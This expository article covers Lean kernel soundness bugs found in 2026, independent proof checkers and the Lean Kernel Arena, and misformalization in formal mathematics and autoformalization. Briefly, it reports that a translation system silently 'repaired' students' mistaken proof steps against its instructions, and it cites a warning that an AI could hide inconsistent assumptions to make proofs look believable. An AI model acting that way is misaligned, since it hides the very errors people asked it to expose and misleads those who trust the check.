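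On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of `False` that no longer involved the Collatz conjecture, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. The kernel now type-checks the arguments for phantom parameters. Joachim Breitner reviewed the change and suggested improvements, and the developers released a patched version the same day.

Comparator alone did not protect against the Collatz bug. Unlike the bug Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier, this one survived export into inert data, and the developers warned in the notes for version 4.32.2 that it worked "even when using comparator" (Lean, 2026). They urged anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

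It is unclear how one file came to exploit two unrelated flaws. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that his AI model had seen the report of the nanoda flaw. Breitner hypothesizes that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available. People who had updated nanoda were safe if the model combined the reported flaw with a new one, but they were safe only by luck if it found both flaws by itself.

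### Further flaws in August and September

The search for similar mistakes continued. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve kernel fixes and improvements. Five of them repair soundness bugs, including the two from July. Only the Collatz bug and one other affected users of Comparator. In the other bug, the kernel failed to recognise some expressions that might turn out to stand for `Prop`, the type of propositions, so it could miss cases where the special rules for `Prop` applied.

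Version 4.34.0 followed on September 14 and closed three more routes to a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The Lean (2026) notes for that version describe the flaws and their repairs:

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it saves the answers. It had saved them in a way that assumed that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. The kernel's equality test does not always obey this rule, because it can fail to recognise a true equality. Its answer to one question could therefore depend on which questions it had already answered. The kernel now saves each pair separately.
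- **Recognising propositions.** When the kernel could not work out whether a term was a proposition, it answered "no" where it should have rejected the term. This skipped a safeguard that stops people from extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so data hidden in them must stay out of reach. The kernel now rejects such terms.
- **Counting references.** Lean's runtime, the software that supports a running Lean program, counts how many parts of the program are using each object in memory, so that it can discard objects nobody needs. A very large count could overflow and return to zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`. The counter now stays at its limit.

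All three flaws required deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to users with ordinary Lean projects. An earlier point release, recorded in the Lean Language Reference, had already fixed at least two of them. But a description of a flaw can quickly become an attack. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from the report about remembered comparisons.

Lean is not the only proof assistant with this problem. People using Anthropic's model Claude have found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq.

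The flaws were there before anyone looked this hard, so a run of discoveries like this doesn't mean that kernels have become worse. Each repair also leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to use. De Bruijn argued for small checkers on the assumption that a logician would read the code and be convinced. Searching for flaws now takes less effort, and capable models find mistakes that such readers missed.

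### How much belongs in a kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, stated his objection in the title of his Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode, *Why is it all in the kernel?* He was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and for all he knows someone will discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

In Isabelle's most widely used logic, a package outside the kernel constructs each inductive type from simpler notions and has to prove that it behaves correctly. A mistake in the package normally produces an error message, because the kernel rejects the faulty proof. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, so a mistake there can produce a false theorem. Four of the twelve kernel changes in Lean 4.33.0 concern inductive types, which supports Paulson's objection.

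One reply is that Lean's kernel needs the rules for computing with inductive types, which Isabelle can treat as ordinary theorems. To decide whether two types match, Lean's kernel may have to evaluate functions, and many of these use recursion on inductive types. Moving more of the work outside the kernel would probably also make proof terms longer and checking slower. De Moura adds that Lean's underlying theory was sound and that the Collatz bug was in the implementation, which failed to apply one of the theory's rules.

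De Moura's distinction matters because a second program that applies the same rules correctly will reject the bad proof. But it does not fully answer Paulson's objection, because each rule in a kernel needs code, and somebody can forget a check in any of it. Removing inductive types from the kernel would have made the Collatz bug much less likely, but it would not have prevented the overflow in the runtime. Lean's developers have responded by adding checks to the kernel and promising to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. In version 4.34.0, for instance, the kernel also type-checks the rules it generates for recursion on inductive types.

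### Independent kernels and the Arena

Developers of independent kernels usually use another programming language and different shortcuts, hoping to make different mistakes. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), disagreement between such kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone".

This worked for most of the five flaws that could reach an outside checker, which were the Collatz bug, the August bug concerning `Prop`, and Selsam's three. Up-to-date nanoda stops the known exploits of four of them. For example, the overflow does not affect it because it does not run on Lean's runtime. It shared only the mistake about recognising propositions, so it accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel.

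How much a second checker adds depends partly on whose code it derives from. lean4lean is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official C++ code and "not really an independent implementation". It had the Collatz bug too, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the C++ version. Yet Lean's developers believe it did not have nanoda's mistake about recognising propositions, so a checker closely based on the official kernel can still catch a bug that a less closely related one misses. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental fork of nanoda that skips some comparisons between the types of proofs, so running it alongside nanoda mostly means running the same code twice.

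The Lean Kernel Arena tests all these programs on a common set of files. Some files contain invalid proofs that a checker should reject, and others contain valid proofs that it should accept. A third group covers corner cases that are not known to affect soundness, so these files have no expected answer. A checker may also decline a file that uses features it does not support. The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. This order is right because accepting an invalid proof can lead people to rely on a false theorem, which is worse than the time lost when a checker rejects a valid proof.

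The project has grown quickly. In February, *Kernel Arena Update* (Breitner, 2026) listed five checkers, three of them serious and complete. The Arena's results now cover 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL. The suite has 97 invalid proofs, up from 49 in the results for sonanoda, along with 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases. One invalid proof, `nested-unused-param`, seems from its name to test for the Collatz bug, and lean4lean now rejects it.

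Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel gets every valid and invalid test right, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. nanoda is also recorded as rejecting all 97 invalid proofs, but that count may include crashes and other failures, which the Lean Kernel Arena cannot distinguish from nanoda's rejections. lean4lean accepts no invalid proof but wrongly rejects seven valid ones.

Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. One of the nine is a checker that an AI agent wrote entirely, using Claude Code, in a new language called Vow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two of the invalid proofs. Programmers who work separately can also overlook the same difficult case. Six entries, from at least four different projects, accept the same invalid proof about recursion on nested types.

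A perfect score shows that a checker handles the mistakes people already know about. The official kernel would presumably have done well on the tests that existed the day before Kumar published his file. The tests are most useful for stopping old bugs from returning and for giving developers of new checkers a list of mistakes to avoid.

Proof checkers are fast enough that running time doesn't justify using only one. The Arena estimates that checking all of Mathlib takes 33.7 minutes of processor time with the official kernel, 16 minutes with nanoda, and 63 seconds with the fastest entry.

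### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1 percent of bad proofs. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate. The chance that both accept a particular bad proof is 1 percent multiplied by the chance that the second accepts it given that the first has.

If two checkers each accept an invalid proof 1 time in 100, and they fail independently, the chance that both accept it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If shared flaws lead the second checker to accept a tenth of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, the chance is ten times as high, at 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the second checker has every flaw of the first, the chance stays at 1 in 100, and running the second checker adds no protection.

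A tenth may be too optimistic, since nanoda shared one of the five recent flaws that could have affected it, or a fifth. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they are not a random sample because people found them by looking for flaws. But they make the figure of 1 in 10,000 hard to defend for any real pair of checkers.

Both figures are for bad proofs that arise without regard to the checkers' weaknesses, as honest mistakes do, so they don't apply to an author who searches for flaws. Someone who wants a false theorem accepted can try again after each rejection. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing both checkers, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 percent after 5,000.

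A skilled searcher doesn't need this much luck. The source code of both checkers is public, as are many reports of their bugs, so the searcher can look for a flaw in each and write one file that exploits both, as the Collatz file did. The two flaws can be unrelated. If one file can exploit both, it will pass both checkers every time, however rare such files are among bad proofs.

A second checker helps against such an author, who must then find a second flaw and make it compatible with the first. A third checker adds more work of the same kind. Extra checkers help more if users install updates promptly, because an old version has a known flaw that the author can use without searching. The benefit cannot be expressed as a probability without knowing how many flaws remain and how good the author is at finding them. AI models are making the search easier for attackers and defenders alike, but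 defenders have to find every usable flaw.

### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

Another defence is to prove that a checker has no such flaws. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly so that theorems about the program could be stated and proved in Lean itself. The project formally describes Lean's type theory, the rules that determine which terms have which types, and aims to prove that the checker accepts only what those rules allow. Carneiro has so far proved this for parts of the checker. Calling lean4lean simply "verified" would be misleading, because the Collatz bug entered it through code ported from the official kernel.

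Even a finished proof of this kind would cover only the checker's source code, so it would assume that the compiler, the runtime and the computer carry out that code correctly. It would not have ruled out the overflow that Selsam reported, which was in Lean's runtime, also used by programs written in Lean. Arithmetic libraries can cause similar problems. Lean uses one called GMP for very large whole numbers, and since Lean 4.34.0 it has required GMP 6.3.0 or later, because bugs in older versions of GMP could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

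Some program also has to check the correctness proof. If the official kernel does so, a soundness bug in that kernel could let a faulty correctness proof through. This circularity poses a limited risk, because an honest author is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, and other kernels can check the same proof. But the result still depends on at least one checker that nobody has verified in this way.

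Even a checker that follows Lean's logical rules perfectly could accept a false theorem if those rules allowed a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof of Lean's consistency has to assume something stronger. Carneiro gave an argument that interprets Lean's theory in ordinary set theory, with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. Set theory with this assumption and Lean's theory are equiconsistent, meaning that if either is free of contradiction, so is the other. Few set theorists would worry about the assumption, but as of 2025 the argument existed only on paper, and the lean4lean project had not yet formalised it.

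The formal description of Lean's rules must also be correct. If it leaves out a condition, a checker can follow it exactly and still accept bad proofs. People have to check the description themselves, but that is easier than checking a kernel with all its shortcuts for speed, because the description is much shorter.

Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have correctness proofs. con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust, so only con-leche depends on Lean's runtime. In the Arena, each accepts 144 of the 150 valid proofs, rejects 94 of the 97 invalid ones, and declines the rest, so neither gives a wrong answer. These results don't show what the correctness proofs cover. Before relying on either correctness proof, a reader would need to find out which parts of the program it includes, which description of Lean's rules it uses, and whether it proves or assumes that those rules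 are consistent.

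## How a formal statement comes to say the wrong thing

A bug-free checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This happens when the formal statement is well formed but does not mean what its author or reader intended, an error called a misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open research problems. Contributors to the collection have repaired 291 misformalizations so far.

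No kernel can detect a misformalization, because it never receives the author's intention. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone asks an AI system to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean. The system mistakes "odd" for "prime" and then translates the altered sentence perfectly. Lean compiles the result, and a proof is easy to find because Euclid already proved that there are infinitely many primes. A second user who had asked for the theorem about primes could have received the same file. The kernel has to give both users the same verdict, although the file is correct only for the second.

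### Connectives, brackets and quantifiers

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists, but this theorem seems to settle the question.

```lean
theorem odd_perfect : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n → Nat.Perfect n :=
  ⟨2, fun h => absurd h (by decide)⟩
```

`∃ n : ℕ, Odd n → Nat.Perfect n` means that there is a natural number n such that if n is odd, then n is perfect. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the proof only has to give the number 2 and check that it is not odd. To state that an odd perfect number exists, the author needed `Odd n ∧ Nat.Perfect n`, with "and" in place of "if ... then". Using "and" where "if ... then" is needed can make a true claim false. Every odd number has an odd square, but `∀ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ Odd (n ^ 2)` means that every natural number is odd and has an odd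 square.

A misplaced bracket can have a similar effect. Problem 1054 in a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions asks whether the ratios f(n)/n, for a certain function f, exceed every bound, or equivalently, whether their limit superior is infinite. In an early version in the DeepMind collection, one bracket closed too late, so Lean took the limit superior of the statements "f(n)/n = ∞" instead of the ratios. Lean allows this, and treats the result as true if infinitely many of the statements are true. But every ratio is finite, so the formal version of this open problem could immediately be answered "no".

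The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Their faithful version, without its proof, is:

```lean
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
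    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that f reaches its maximum on K at some point x. Their unfaithful version keeps the assumptions but ends with `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`. Here x can depend on y, so the prover can choose x = y, which reduces the goal to `f y ≤ f y`, and finish without using continuity or compactness.

The same mistake can be much harder to see when one of the quantifiers is implicit. Erdős Problem 944 is the question of whether graphs with certain properties exist. The contributor had declared the vertex set V earlier in the file, so the theorem in Lean was a claim about graphs on every possible V. In the corrected version, the question is whether there is some V with a suitable graph on it.

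### Familiar symbols with unfamiliar rules

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers has to return a natural number for every input, so Lean's designers set 3 − 5 to 0. Division by zero also returns 0.

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n - 5 ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
example (x : ℝ) : x / 0 = 0 := div_zero x
```

The condition n − 5 ≥ 0 fails for the integer n = 3, but it always holds in Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. Neither this convention nor x / 0 = 0 makes Lean inconsistent. For example, the rule that (x / y) · y = x still requires y to be nonzero, so nobody can use x / 0 = 0 to derive a contradiction from it.

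*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists more of these conventions. The natural numbers include 0, division of whole numbers rounds down so that 7 / 2 = 3, and the integral of a function that has no integral is 0. A proof that a certain integral equals 0 may therefore show only that the function has no integral. The conventions don't always change a statement's meaning, so a reader has to work out whether the unusual case can arise. For example, subtracting 1 from n² is safe if the problem concerns only odd n, because n² is then at least 1.

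Types can also change the value of an expression that looks complete. In the rational numbers, 1 / 2 * 2 equals 1. In the natural numbers, 1 / 2 rounds down to 0, so the expression equals 0. *Formal Conjectures* warns that if a problem leaves the answer blank, as in `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, Lean may infer the type from the answer, so a solver could fill in either 0 or 1 and be right. The collection now fixes the type of the answer in advance.

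Of the 291 repairs, 103 fixed errors of this kind, where the contributor overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation. Another 140 fixed statements that misrepresented the source in some other way, such as a wrong quantifier or connective or a missing assumption. Only 9 fixed syntax errors, such as the bracket in Problem 1054.

### Missing assumptions and impossible ones

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. An author who writes `ℕ` and forgets to exclude zero gets this:

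```lean
theorem flt_wrong (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

It is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The repair is to add the assumptions that a, b and c are not zero.

It can be difficult to tell how much an assumption matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space V has finite dimension, which they call essential. The exercise calls for a subspace U of V that a linear map T sends onto its whole range, and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T (the vectors that T sends to zero). Such a U exists in every dimension, because any complement of the null space is suitable, and Lean's standard axioms include choice, which guarantees that every subspace has a complement. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise and still true.

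Mohammad and Sheikh make the opposite misjudgement about their example, the theorem that a group homomorphism (a map that respects the group operation) is injective if it sends only the identity to the identity. The theorem is false for monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, but they would flag a monoid version only as a change of convention that doesn't affect what can be proved. A counterexample is the map that sends 0 to 0 and every other natural number to 1, where the operation is addition on the inputs and "take the larger" on the outputs. Only 0 goes to 0, yet 1 and 2 both go to 1. In both cases people who study misformalization were wrong about one assumption, and finding this out required doing part of the work of proving the theorem.

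An extra assumption weakens a theorem, because the theorem then covers fewer cases. Boris Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle to prove a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 that accidentally included an extra assumption. Luckily, Aristotle's proof did not use it.

Assumptions that contradict each other are worse, because no case satisfies them all. The theorem is then vacuously true, and any conclusion follows from its assumptions. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found an example when they gave an AI translator called Kimina a correct step of reasoning and then a falsified copy, with 51 in place of 45. For the correct step Kimina declared x to be a real number. For the falsified one it declared x to be a natural number. Simplified, the result looks like this:

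```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51
```

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 5 = 45, so the conclusion is wrong for the real x that satisfies the assumption. But x in the formal statement is a natural number, and no natural number satisfies the assumption, so the theorem is provable, with a clean axiom report.

An assumption can be impossible to satisfy without being obviously so. An earlier version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench expressed that N is the smallest period of a sequence by assuming that no number below N is a period. This apparently included 0, which is always a period because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Rute warned in December 2025 that an AI system could also place inconsistent variables before a theorem to make its proof look believable. A reader who starts at the word `theorem` would miss them.

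Programs can catch some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of the warnings, the program had a certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. Many of the versions share the same problems, so these figures are not an error rate.

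### A wrong definition below a correct theorem

A theorem can look right and still be wrong because of a definition in another file. One definition in the DeepMind collection was for groups of polynomial growth. Starting from the identity and combining members of a finite set S, one can reach a certain number of group elements in at most n steps. The group has polynomial growth if this number stays below C · nᵈ for some constants C and d. The original definition, with minor simplifications, was:

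```lean
def HasPolynomialGrowth (G : Type*) [Group G] : Prop :=
  ∃ S : Set G, S.Finite ∧ Subgroup.closure S = ⊤ ∧
    ∃ (C : ℝ) (d : ℕ), C > 0 ∧
      ∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

The formal definition of polynomial growth required constants C and d such that, for every n ≥ 0, at most C · nᵈ elements of the group can be reached in n steps. In zero steps one element can be reached, the identity, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d is also 0. With d = 0 the bound is the constant C, so only finite groups satisfy the definition. This excludes the integers under addition, a standard example of polynomial growth. The correction was to require the bound only for n > 0.

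Suppose someone had used the original definition to state a famous theorem of Mikhail Gromov.

```lean
theorem gromov (G : Type*) [Group G] [Group.FG G] :
    HasPolynomialGrowth G ↔ IsVirtuallyNilpotent G
```

Gromov's theorem is that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent, a technical condition that all finite groups and all commutative groups satisfy. The difficult half is proving that polynomial growth implies virtual nilpotence. Under the faulty definition, only finite groups have polynomial growth, so this half is trivial. The other half becomes false, because the integers are commutative, and therefore virtually nilpotent, but infinite. The error is entirely in the definition, and the lines that state the theorem need no correction.

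Another definition in the collection, meant for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. A polynomial has coefficient 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that assumed it would have been vacuous.

A library definition can also have a misleading name. Erdős Problem 274 is about dividing a group exactly into pieces of different sizes. A contributor used Mathlib's `Partition` for subgroups, which requires only that the pieces together generate the group, a weaker condition than covering it. For instance, the even numbers and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, since 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set contains 5.

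The risk of formalizing the wrong statement depends on how many definitions the statement relies on. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, rates the risk as relatively low for such conjectures because they need little beyond integers and elementary operations, whereas more advanced objects rest on long chains of Mathlib definitions. The comparison is fair, although zero and subtraction can cause errors in elementary statements too.

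An odd definition may be harmless in a particular theorem. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 72 = 2³ · 3². *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026) checks by machine that no three consecutive numbers below 10¹⁴ are all powerful. It uses an existing definition under which 0 and 1 count as powerful. This cannot affect the result, because any run of three that starts at 0 or 1 includes 2, which is not powerful. The definition would matter in a theorem about the smallest powerful number.

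### What a proof, a disproof or a failure reveals

A formal statement can be trivially true, false because of a flaw, a different hard theorem, or equivalent to what the author intended. The table shows the result a prover gives in each case, assuming the checker is sound.

| The formal statement is | Successful proof | Successful disproof | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially true | Possible, and often suspiciously short | Impossible | Unlikely with a strong prover |
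| False because of a flaw | Impossible | Possible, and the counterexample often points to the flaw | Looks like a hard problem |
| A different hard theorem | Looks like success | Looks like a refutation of the intended claim | Looks like a hard problem |
| Equivalent to the intent | Settles the question | Settles the question | Leaves the question open |

A proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and that statement may be trivial or differ from the intended problem. The intended claim may also still hold when the formal statement is disproved. *Formal Conjectures* therefore requires people to inspect any result for an open problem by hand.

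Proving or disproving a translated statement in Lean reveals more about the translation when people already know whether the original is valid. Cornish and colleagues use this in their benchmark. If a step of reasoning is valid and Lean disproves its translation, the translator has introduced an error. If the step is invalid and Lean proves its translation, the translator has silently corrected it. A translator can pass both tests and still produce statements unrelated to the source, as in their hypothetical example of one that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1.

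A failed proof attempt reveals least, because the prover may be too weak or the statement false. *OEIS Open* also notes a remote possibility that Lean's axioms settle neither the statement nor its negation. Repeated failure can still hint that the statement is false. *AI4SLT* (2026), on formalising statistical learning theory, reports three false target statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which fails if the curve can rise above the rectangle. In each case the AI agent kept leaving a `sorry` and proposed ever more drastic restructuring of the proof, until a person found a counterexample to the statement. *AI4SLT* calls the danger "a successful proof of a false statement", but a sound kernel would never accept one. The false statements wasted time, but a weakened statement that happens to be true is more dangerous,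 because it can be proved without any failure to reveal the mistake.

An audit of 100 statements from the DeepMind collection, a mixture of solved research problems and simpler supporting statements, found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. At most two of those three allowed a trivial shortcut. The figure of 14 is a lower bound. People had reviewed these statements before the audit, so less carefully reviewed collections could be worse.

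The word "equivalent" in the table needs some care, because any two proved theorems are provably equivalent. If P and Q both have proofs, then "P implies Q" follows from the proof of Q alone, and the converse follows from the proof of P. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. By this definition, their trivial version of the extreme value theorem is faithful, and so is a theorem about primes that should have been about odd numbers. A useful test is whether someone can show the equivalence by unfolding definitions and taking routine steps, without proving either theorem.

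### When the informal statement is at fault

Some formal statements are wrong because the source was vague or mistaken. *Formal Conjectures* attributes 252 of its 291 repairs to bad translations of an accurate and explicit source. In 23 cases, the source was accurate but omitted something that specialists take for granted. In the other 16, the source did not express the intended claim. Errors in the source may be underrepresented, since a Lean expert who does not know the field will find them hardest to fix.

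The first Lean version of a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green omitted a condition. The question asks whether, for any two sufficiently large sets of numbers between 1 and N, adding a member of one to a member of the other must sometimes give a composite number. Green meant the question for large N, but the Lean version covered every N. At N = 1 both sets contain only the number 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime.

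Other sources contain plain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem that gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The source had swapped x and u, so the left side should be u + x√3. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, u is 1 and the source's left side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The corrected left side is 1, which is the power for n = 0.

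Errors can also arise when mathematicians repeat a problem. Erdős Problem 918 is about colouring the vertices of a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. It asks whether there is an enormous infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain smaller infinite size needs at most countably many colours. The words "at most" appear in a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal but not in a 1969 paper by Erdős, and they were also missing from the catalogue. Without them, every such subgraph must need infinitely many colours. A subgraph with no edges needs only one, so the answer is trivially "no".

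These cases show that faithfulness is different from correctness. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one it stands for. A literal translation of the faulty equation above would be faithful but still a misformalization, because nobody intended to state a false result. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) asks its judges to assess faithfulness regardless of whether the statement is true. If they cannot settle what a phrase in the source means, they mark it as undecided rather than guess.

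Repairing the source can also be a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Some students made small slips, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not compile a literal translation, so the system revised it until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake. This happened in 12 cases, although the system was told to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Repairing a conjecture in a catalogue is usually welcome if somebody announces the change, but repairing a proof that someone wants checked hides the error that the check was meant to find.

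### When the screen shows a different statement

The way software displays a formal statement can mislead even a careful reader. Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, named this problem after Robert Pollack, whose advice to read only the statement and its definitions relies on an accurate display. Kubota summarises Pollack-consistency as a system's ability to correctly read back the formulas it has printed. A system without this ability can show the user one statement when its kernel has checked another.

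A statement copied from Lean's default display can change meaning. Suppose Lean has checked that 1 / 2 * 2 = 1 in the rational numbers. It prints `1 / 2 * 2 = 1` without the type. If the user pastes this text into a new file, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, and the statement is false. Lean has a setting that shows the types of numerals, but the reader has to know that it is needed.

A similar problem occurs in Isabelle. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) gives the example of a pair (c, d) whose two parts must have the same type. If the pair is printed without type annotations, Isabelle reads it back as a more general pair whose parts may have different types. Printing enough annotations restores the original.

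A theorem can also be misread when a name in it has been given a new meaning. *Stateless HOL* (2011) modifies the proof assistant HOL Light so that users can remove a definition and reuse its name. An older theorem about the removed definition stays valid, but on the screen it appears to be about the new one. The kernel is still sound, and the fault is in the code that prints and reads formulas. A simple fix is for the printing code to report an error when a name no longer has its old meaning.

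A display can read back correctly and still be unfaithful. A program that printed "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", then swapped them again on reading, would pass the test every time. Comparator compares the stored statements directly, so it doesn't depend on the display. But its user still has to write the trusted version, and someone who types `1 / 2 * 2 = 1` there, thinking of rational numbers, has asked for a proof of something false.

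## Translating mathematics by machine, and measuring whether the meaning survives

In autoformalization, an AI system translates informal mathematics into formal code. This saves most of the labour of writing formal statements, but a system can produce thousands of them before anyone reads one, so developers filter the output automatically. The misformalizations described in the previous section reach users when these filters miss them.

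### From a sentence to a formal statement

Take the sentence "If r is rational and x is irrational, then r + x is irrational." A typical system gives it to a language model, often with some example translations, and asks for a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The first candidate might be this:

```lean
theorem sum_irrational (r : ℚ) (x : IrratNum) : Irrational (r + x) := by
  sorry
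```

Lean rejects it because Mathlib has no type called `IrratNum`. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, use this invented type to illustrate a common fault. The system can now send the error message back to the model and ask for a repair. Here are two repairs that the model might return:

```lean
theorem repair_A (r : ℚ) (x : ℝ) (hx : Irrational x) :
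    Irrational (r + x) := by
  sorry

theorem repair_B (r : ℚ) (x : ℝ) : Irrational (r + x) := by
  sorry
```

Repair A is faithful, but Repair B omits the condition that x is irrational, so it is false when r and x are both 0. Lean compiles both because it checks only that the names exist and that each operation receives arguments of a suitable type.

A system can also generate many candidate translations, discard those that do not compile, and pick one of the rest, for instance by majority vote. Poiroux and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. With 50 candidates per exercise, the share of correct translations rose from 31.0 to 45.1 percent. They found that a correct translation was often among the candidates and the main difficulty was identifying it.

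### How a repair can change the meaning

Dai, Yan and Lin (2026) report in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* that the share of translations that compile has risen from about 53 to about 76 percent in two years. To find out what this improvement consists of, they ran a recent model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with and without compiler feedback, and recorded separately whether each translation compiled and whether it had the right meaning.

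On 186 exercises, feedback raised the number of fully correct translations by 34 to 36, depending on the method. About 64 percent of this gain came from translations that already had the right meaning but failed to compile. Feedback also fixed 87.5 percent of the translations that had originally compiled with the wrong meaning, but it introduced eight new errors of this kind, so their total hardly changed. The compile rate alone would not have revealed the new errors.

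Sometimes a faithful translation cannot compile at all. Suppose a student writes that A · A is symmetric, where A is a matrix with two rows and three columns. A and A have incompatible sizes for multiplication, so Lean rejects the literal version:

```lean
theorem literal (A : Matrix (Fin 2) (Fin 3) ℝ) : (A * A).IsSymm
```

If the system inserts a transpose, the statement compiles and is true:

```lean
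theorem repaired (A : Matrix (Fin 2) (Fin 3) ℝ) : (A * A.transpose).IsSymm
```

The silent repairs in *LeanSide*, described in the previous section, were of this kind. The correct response would have been to report that the step does not make sense as written.

### Errors in translations made by hand

Researchers judged machines against early benchmarks of formal statements that people had written by hand, but later audits found many errors in them. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in the published Lean 4 versions of 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries (31.8 percent) and released a corrected set called ProofNet#.

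Another audit, *Ground False* (2026), judged 204 of 367 ProofNet statements unfaithful, or 56 percent. Of these, 104 were false as written, and the other 100 were not false but did not match their source. The two audits may have used different versions of the benchmark or different standards, so the higher figure doesn't mean that ProofNet got worse. *Ground False* also combined Lean, a language model and human review to check six other benchmarks, and found between 4.8 and 60.0 percent of statements unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. With a range that wide, we can't infer much about a reference statement's quality from the fact that people wrote it.

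The benchmark miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly from mathematical competitions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of them. Sixteen formal statements were unprovable because of faults such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Many others were easier than the original problems. For example, a formal version might cover only non-negative real numbers where the problem was about all real numbers, or give away an answer that contestants had to find.

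These discrepancies had hidden a weakness in AI systems that start from the informal problem. The best translator was reported to be 97 percent accurate on miniF2F, and one prover could solve 70.8 percent of the formal problems. If both figures had held when the two were combined, the pair should have solved about 69 percent (0.97 × 0.708). Ospanov and colleagues compared the final theorems with the original problems and found that the pair had solved 34.8 percent. The translator's 97 percent came from grading by a language model, and human reviewers were much stricter. The prover's score had also been measured on simplified statements, and a faithful translation could be harder to prove.

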